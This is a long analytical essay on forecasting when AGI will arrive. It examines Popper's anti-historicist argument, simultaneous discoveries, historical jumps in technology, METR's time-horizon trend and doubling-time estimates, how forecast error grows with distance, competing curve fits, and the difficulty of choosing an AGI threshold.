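Philosophers have long disputed Popper's logic. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. One objection, set out in Mises Wire, is that the second step of his argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. But that doesn't show that any such knowledge exists, or how much. A professor who tells his students that they can't know the answers they don't know is right, even if they know every answer on the exam.

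This objection is logically correct, but it changes little in practice. Everyone expects people to discover things that nobody has thought of, and even the essay in Mises Wire says so. But then the argument rests on experience, which we can also use to estimate how large such surprises usually are. Popper's first step also relies on experience, because his argument applies to the future only if knowledge keeps growing and shaping events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered this extremely likely because of the evidence so far. This inference is sensible, but it also extrapolates a trend.

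The move from the second step to the third is a bigger problem for using the argument against AI forecasts. An outcome can be fairly predictable even if it depends on things that nobody can predict. A life insurer doesn't know which customers will die next year, but it has a good idea how many will. Taylor, in *Flogging a Straw Man*, a defence of Marx, accepts that Popper may have shown that nobody can know the exact future state of a society, but adds that history might still have broad patterns, like the stages in an organism's life. McDonough, writing on the historian Oswald Spengler, likewise concludes that Popper refuted certain forms of historicism, particularly the "scientific" kind.

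A date for AGI is somewhere between an exact state and a broad pattern. It requires some regularity in when people solve problems.

### Discoveries that several people make at once

Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which is one reason to think that there is such regularity. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that had more than one independent inventor. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single person. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples in a chapter on simultaneous invention. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once there were railways and electric motors.

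The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives several more famous examples of the same pattern. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of researchers are paying attention to the problem.

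The second condition makes timing more regular. Suppose 20 teams work independently on a problem, and each has a 5% chance of solving it in any given year. Nobody could predict which team will succeed or what its solution will look like, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% within a year (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 95% within three years. There is also about a one-in-four chance that two or more teams succeed in the first year, so simultaneous discoveries should be common.

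But if all 20 teams lack the same tool or concept, their chances are no longer independent. Every team will fail until someone supplies it, and hiring another hundred teams may not help much. The calculation is useful only if Merton's first condition already holds, which is often clear only afterwards. Ogburn and Thomas themselves thought inventions could not be known in advance. It was easy to call the electric railway inevitable in 1922, when anyone could name the two things it required, but there is no agreed list of what AGI requires.

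The historical record has other weaknesses as evidence about dates. Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiple discoveries, so their list doesn't show how many inventions had only one inventor, or how many came decades after they were possible. "At about the same time" can also be a loose description. They name five claimants to the steamboat, including the Marquis de Jouffroy, who ran one in France in 1783, and Robert Fulton, whose successful service on the Hudson began in 1807. Those dates are 24 years apart, which is short compared with the history of boats but longer than the gap between most of the AGI forecasts now in dispute.

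The record of past discoveries is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can know anything about how far off a discovery is. Many well-funded groups with similar tools are working on AI and watching one another closely. If such groups can solve the remaining problems, the date of artificial general intelligence shouldn't depend much on one person's insight.

### How often technology jumps

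A forecaster who extends a trend also needs to know how often an unexpected invention breaks the trend. AI Impacts studied this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the machine arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point stood out.

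The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, asked other people for suggestions, and then collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas. Because this method favored trends with jumps, their results are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump of ten years or more | 20 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one large, robust jump | 12 of 38 (32%) |
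| Separate events behind the large, robust jumps | 10 |
| Large, robust jumps per trend | about 0.001 a year |
| Share of new data points that were large, robust jumps | 1.4% |
| Average share of a trend's total progress that came from them | 14% |

At a rate of 0.001 a year, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given decade. That figure is probably too low, because some of the histories include thousands of years in which little happened and the records are poor. For a fast-moving field, the share of data points that contain such jumps is a better guide. Large jumps are rare by either measure, even among trends that the researchers picked because they expected to find some.

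Great inventions often caused no large jump in the relevant trend. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend, and optical fibre did not do so for progress in telecommunications. In AI, the ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, didn't cause one either, though the group had only two earlier years of competition data to compare it with. As with Moore's law, someone extending these trends would have been roughly right.

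Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events behind the large jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. Some of them weren't very surprising. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace argues that someone tracking the speed of rockets could likewise have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. AI may also produce jumps of this sort if systems improve steadily but are of little use for a job until they can do all of it.

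Other jumps did depend on new science. Physicists thought the leading theory of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin. Over a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were then more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best of those explosives. Grace notes that by the time people understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already well worth building them on a huge scale.

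The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researchers fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve soon failed, since nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

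The study was designed to find progress that came early. It didn't count trends that stopped, which are Masrani's concern. After the great pyramids, for example, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The study also found several trends that changed speed. Record superconducting temperatures had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but after the 1987 discovery they rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. A change like that can ruin a dated prediction even without a single large jump, because the error grows every year.

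### Atomic energy in 1933

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He later recalled thinking of the chain reaction soon afterwards, while crossing a street. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough lump would release energy on an industrial scale.

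Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing particles at atoms, most of the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. Better apparatus would not have changed that soon. But he mistakenly treated a limit on existing methods as a limit on what anyone would think of. He was the world's leading expert, and he made this mistake within weeks of the idea that proved him wrong. People who dismiss AGI because today's methods can't reach it risk making the same mistake.

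The novelist H. G. Wells had done better in 1914 with far less knowledge. In *The World Set Free* he imagined atomic bombs, and had a fictional scientist learn to release atomic energy in 1933. The year was luck, but the rest wasn't entirely luck, because physicists already knew from radioactivity that atoms contained enormous amounts of energy. Wells could foresee what releasing that energy would do without knowing how it would be done.

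Szilard's idea wasn't enough to put a date on the bomb either. He didn't know which element would work, or whether any would. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms can split. Within months, physicists in several countries were discussing a bomb, and the United States had one by July 1945. A forecaster in 1939 would still have been very unsure about cost, materials and the course of the war, but she could have listed most of the remaining problems, which she couldn't have done in 1933.

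Much of the disagreement about AGI dates is over which of those two years the present resembles. Someone who thinks researchers already have the main ideas can reasonably estimate a rough date from spending, computing power and past rates of progress. Someone who thinks a central idea is still missing may be able to use the same trends to estimate how quickly companies would use the idea once they had it, but can learn very little from them about when anyone will think of it.

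## How a trend line becomes a date, and how the error grows

Someone who thinks researchers already have the main ideas for AGI can turn a trend into a date with a few lines of arithmetic. Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizon. METR publishes its data, so outsiders have been able to test how much the dates depend on choices the chart doesn't show.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

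*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine-learning research. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run about thirty times faster.

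METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. It takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits this curve to the results:

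*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, *β* is about 0.86, and this model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 12% of hundred-hour tasks.

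Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings in about six years. According to the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

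Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any one model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick easy ones, every model's horizon would be too high, and the line would move up without becoming steeper.

### How the doubling time got shorter

In January 2026, METR revised its measurements in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which kept the method but enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published another update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human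 Work* (2026) reports that the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

| Measurement | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| METR, version 1.1, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR, version 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
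| METR, version 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | Recent leading models | About 3.6 months |

The three figures from version 1.1 come from one data set and differ only in the year the line starts, yet the longest is more than twice the shortest. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) likewise put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. A forecaster who starts the line late gets the current pace but has few models to estimate it from. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and 2025, and put little confidence in that part of the trend.

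The trend line also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper although neither model had changed.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between the slow trend and the fast one. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by November the newest models were at about a 40-hour work week.

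The online post *METR Time Horizons* gives the same change in yearly terms. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, while the recent pace was about tenfold. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, took up a large share of spending on computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by November.

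### The date formula

If the horizon is *h*₀ on a starting date and doubles every *T* months, taking base-2 logarithms in the formula for exponential growth gives the date on which it reaches a target *H*:

date = starting date + *T* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. The starting point here is Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues used a target of 167 hours, or one work-month, partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Some people have used a much more distant target, 250,000 hours or 125 work-years, as the threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. Neither target is a definition of AGI, so a model that reached one would not necessarily qualify.

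| Target | Doublings needed | Date if *T* is 4 months | Date if *T* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 (15 months) | April 2028 (27 months) |
| 250,000 hours | 14.3 | November 2030 (57 months) | June 2034 (100 months) |

The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, so an error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the target is further away. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds less than a year to the nearer date but over three and a half years to the more distant one. The current horizon and the target affect the date only through a logarithm, so if either is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, however far away it is.

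People disagree about the target by much more than a factor of two. Moving it from a work-month to 125 work-years delays the date by three and a half years at the faster pace and by more than six at the slower one. Going from Kokotajlo's threshold of one work-year to 125 work-years takes seven more doublings, or 28 months at the faster pace, before allowing for his threshold being set at 80% success. The doubling time makes the most difference between two forecasters with the same distant target, but if they haven't agreed on a target, that disagreement may well account for most of the gap between their dates.

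The date also depends on where the extrapolation starts. If we start from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 and double it every 207 days, it reaches a work-month around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central date was mid-2029, which is later because they extended the fitted line, and o3 lay above it.

Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide for when the horizon would reach a work-month, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though their paper's introduction puts the later end at mid-2031. The faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would have brought the date forward to 2027, which now looks closer to right. A model with a 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of a work-month, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-month by mid-2027, a year before the interval begins. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend,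 which they thought were a larger source of uncertainty than anything they had included.

### How well anyone knows the current horizon

Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the tasks in its set, so a handful of successes or failures changes the estimate a lot.

The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. With a four-month doubling time, the work-month could arrive anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027, and the 125 work-years anywhere from January 2030 to April 2031. Both ranges are about 15 months wide. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the date for the work-month by less than that, but moves the date for the 125 work-years by about three times as much.

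The human times are also uncertain. Of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical people by as much as people usually differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

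METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would understate the horizons of the newest models. The true trend would then be steeper than the measured one.

The horizon also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched what the contractors' times predicted but were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A forecast of when models could replace a company's most experienced staff would therefore start from a lower horizon. A factor of 5 to 18 is about 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds 9 to 17 months at the faster pace.

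### Why the error grows with distance

The interval that Kwa and colleagues calculated accounts for chance variation in the choice of tasks, runs and models, but not in progress itself. Their regression treats each model as a point scattered around a fixed line, so if one year goes unusually well, later models are expected to fall back to the line.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, two Oxford researchers, argue that technology doesn't usually work like this. When engineers find a better process, they keep it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore model progress as a random walk with drift:

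*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*. The drift, *μ*, is the average change per year, and *n*ₜ is that year's random shock, which averages zero and has standard deviation *K*. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the effect of each shock is permanent.

A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes, then extends it from today's value for *τ* years. By then, *τ* new shocks have accumulated. If they are independent, their variances add up to *K*²*τ*. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with variance *K*²/*m*, and she repeats that mistake every year. After *τ* years the mistake is *τ* times as large, so its variance is *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Adding the two gives:

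variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

If she also has to estimate *K* from the same few years, the expected squared error relative to that estimate is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3).

The error from misjudging the drift exceeds the error from new shocks once *τ* is greater than *m*, that is, when the forecaster looks further ahead than her data go back. METR's trend since 2023 covers about three years, so anyone who uses it to date something in 2031 is well past that point.

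Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year on average, with a typical yearly variation of one doubling. With six years of data, a forecast one year ahead has a typical error of about 1.1 doublings, which shifts the date by about four months. Five years ahead, the typical error is about three doublings, or a year, so a 95% range for the date would be about four years wide. With only three years of data, that range would be nearly five years wide. These figures assume that the average pace stays constant.

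### Testing the error formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, many industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from many points in the past, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the previous five yearly changes.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Yearly changes weren't independent, as a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra number, the same for every technology, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every distance. At the longest distances, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data there.

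They also forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year with a *K* of 0.15. They estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction for runs of good and bad years, the formula would have given a chance of about 1%, so a forecaster who treats each year as independent of the last can be much too confident.

This is some of the best evidence against the strong version of the static-analysis objection. The records include trends that broke and inventions that nobody had foreseen, and both affected the errors. The errors were large, but Farmer and Lafond could predict roughly how large they would be without any information about what caused the trends.

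Knowing a cause would not necessarily have helped much. Under Wright's law, cost falls as firms' total production grows, instead of simply with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. Their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The test favours trends in one respect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

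AI is also an extreme case compared with this sample. Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half in an average year, and its yearly variation was about as large as its average yearly change. METR's time horizon has been growing well over twice as fast as that on a logarithmic scale. Its growth has so far been fairly steady for that speed, but nothing in the sample shows how long such a pace can stay steady. Farmer and Lafond also found that errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16. That is what one would expect if the average rates weren't changing, but the time horizon's doubling time seems to have changed within six years.

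### Four curves that fit the same data

So far the calculation has assumed exponential growth. If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling of the 12-hour horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a work-month after about 13 months instead of 15, and 125 work-years after 31 months instead of 57. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last instead, the waits are about 17 months and 117 months. A small, steady change in the doubling time therefore moves the nearer date by about two months but the more distant one by years.

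METR's data so far don't settle which way the curve bends. The online post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses version 1.1 with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data. It estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The writer tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which is exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic curve that speeds up, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. These are the dates at which the horizon reaches each target at 50% success, with 95% intervals:

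| Shape | 167 hours | 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

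Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were the right one. Fitting only the straight line gives a range of a little over two years for the more distant target. Allowing for the quadratic curve and the power law as well widens the range to more than five years, and if the levelling curve is also included, the range has no latest date. The writer says that even the separate intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the human times as exact. The writer also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data didn't change the estimate of that date from the one implied by the starting assumptions.

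A METR researcher replied that the straight line, or a power law with a slight upward bend, would fit better if the data went back to 2019. The writer then added the older models and refitted the curves. The fits were still about equally good, although none of the smooth curves matched the change of pace around 2024 well. On the newer data, the straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's figure.

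The two sides disagreed more about 80% success. By the writer's calculation, METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR had ignored the very hard tasks at each length. METR staff answered that their simpler curve already reflects the mixture of easy and hard tasks, and the writer withdrew part of the criticism. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model from similar data, but it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. On the straight line, the writer's stricter definition of 80% success delays the work-month horizon by 20 months, to October 2030.

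The unit of measurement can also change the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so part of the faster growth in those years may come from the scale. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because time horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

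The post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* broadens this complaint, arguing that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one can't say that ability is growing exponentially. Forecasters can still predict the time horizon itself, since hours are a good unit. But the horizon could keep doubling at a steady pace while ability, in whatever sense matters for AGI, sped up or slowed down.

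### Predicting when growth will level off

People who doubt early dates often say that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, also called a sigmoid, which rises quickly and then flattens. This is true of anything with a physical limit. The difficulty is estimating where the limit is before growth has slowed. A simple S-curve for the time horizon is

*h* = *L* / (1 + 2^(−(*t* − *c*)/*T*))

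where *L* is the ceiling, *c* is the midpoint at which the curve reaches half the ceiling, and *T* is the doubling time early on. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, and *h* is almost exactly *L* × 2^((*t* − *c*)/*T*). If we double the ceiling and move the midpoint later by one doubling time, that expression stays the same. With a four-month doubling time, a ceiling of 1,000 hours and a ceiling of a million hours produce nearly the same early data, with midpoints about 40 months apart.

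In February 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the midpoint had already passed. A second statistical model, which let the AI models' basic abilities and reasoning improve at different rates, put the turning point in the near future. The team wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast. But the next AI model released landed above the curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts.

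A single horizon estimate can be as uncertain as Opus 4.6's, so one model above the curve doesn't settle the question. The later results are stronger evidence. The best model before the Wharton analysis had a horizon of a little over five hours. If the horizon itself had been following an S-curve and was already past the midpoint, it could never have gone much above ten hours. By November the newest models had horizons of about 40 hours. The team was right that an S-curve could fit the data, but within months the new results had ruled out this one.

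Astral Codex Ten gives two other examples of people who predicted a levelling-off too early. For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly forecast that the decline was about to slow, but it continued at the same rate. Successive editions of the World Energy Outlook forecast that yearly additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. Both sets of forecasters were right that the trend couldn't last for ever, but they kept predicting that it would change soon.

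The essay's third example, the airspeed record, did level off. Each type of engine improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for it. As propeller planes approached their limit, a forecaster could have fitted a good S-curve to their speeds and still badly underestimated the record, since jets were coming. Assuming that a new type of engine would always arrive would also have led to a wrong forecast later. An engineer and an economist might have foreseen the end of the trend from their knowledge of engines and budgets rather than from the shape of the line.

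These examples don't establish how often trends continue. The first two were chosen because the forecasters had embarrassed themselves. Someone with the opposite view could collect trends that stopped just after people had extended them, such as processor clock speeds. The essay does show that a critic who expects a trend to level off by a certain date needs a reason for that date. For trends that nobody understands, it uses Lindy's law as a default, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

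### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always follow past data more closely, so a close fit to the past is weak evidence that a curve will predict well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, used it to predict the later part, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after the fitted data.

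They applied this test to four measures of AI ability: METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index combining many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, a single straight line did worse than two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in 2024, brought a one-off jump in performance, and then improved about two to three times as fast as the other models. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concluded that nobody could determine a precise growth rate from these data.

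Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused on in training. The other three measures are mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI therefore suspects that its result may not hold for other kinds of work. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a change there.

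The test is fairer than comparing fits to the past, but it doesn't match the position of a forecaster in early 2024, who couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models because there weren't any. Epoch AI chose that division after the change had happened. Six months is also a short period, about two doublings of the time horizon at the recent pace, while the 125 work-years are more than twelve doublings beyond a work week.

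The two-line fit and the upward-bending curves also imply different forecasts. If reasoning models caused a single change of pace, the new line should stay straight until something else changes, and the date formula works with a doubling time of around four months. If progress is speeding up continuously, four months is already too long, and the distant dates it gives are much too late. Six-month tests can't yet distinguish the two. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a view about what caused the change in 2024 and whether it will happen again.

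## Why a benchmark score does not settle when AGI arrives

Even if all forecasters agreed on a trend line and it turned out to be right, they would still have to decide which point on it counts as AGI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* treats this as the main problem with extrapolation. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They accept that a trend that has held steady for many years will often continue for another year or two, but people usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given height.

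Their example is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the word that comes next a probability of one in twenty, on average, its perplexity is 20, and better models have lower values. Researchers can extend that trend, but they can't work out from a future perplexity how well the model will play chess without running it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of the ability to kill everyone, so their book doesn't use such trends to set dates.

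The time horizon is easier to understand than perplexity because most people have some idea what a week of work is. A forecaster can also learn which levels matter by trying new models, as Kokotajlo did when he lowered his threshold after using Claude Opus 4.6. This helps most when the milestone is already close.

### No finite time horizon is AGI

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI able to complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% time horizon on their measure. Its success rate would never drop below 50%, however long the task. A plain exponential never reaches infinity, so they conclude that if people ever build such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential and reach infinity on the date the system arrives.

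In the earlier example of superexponential growth, the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The infinitely many doublings together take 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon, counting from February 2026, becomes infinite in June 2029. If each doubling instead takes 5% less time than the last, that happens in October 2032, and if 15% less, in the spring of 2028. Yet the first three doublings take 11.4 months in the 5% case and 10.3 in the 15% case, a difference that would be very hard to detect in METR's data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date.

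The argument depends on defining AGI as able to do every mental task. An AI that could do nearly all mental work might still fail at the very longest tasks, and its horizon would then be finite. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a machine that only matched them might have a finite horizon too. And an infinite horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't be enough for AGI, because most of those tasks are in software, and a system could complete software tasks of any length but still be bad at other work, such as law.

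### What doubt about the threshold costs

One forecaster might think that a horizon of 40 hours, a work week, is enough for AGI, while another might want 40,000 hours, or 20 work-years. The second horizon is a thousand times the first, which is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At a four-month doubling time, the two forecasters' dates would be 40 months apart. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so ten doublings could take from 35 to 53 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all ten take 26 months.

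A thousandfold disagreement is plausible. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and its researchers found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. If AI's horizon in some kind of work is a thousandth of its programming horizon and doubles just as fast, it will reach any given length 40 months later than its programming horizon does. The date of AGI then depends on which kind of work included in the definition gets there last.

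METR also explains why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI take over every job with an eight-hour day. The people it timed were new to each project, while an experienced employee already knows the code and their colleagues. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

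Even among software tasks of similar length, a model's success rate can vary widely around the average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so an employer could not have got the latter done by running the model again.

### Tasks that need judgement

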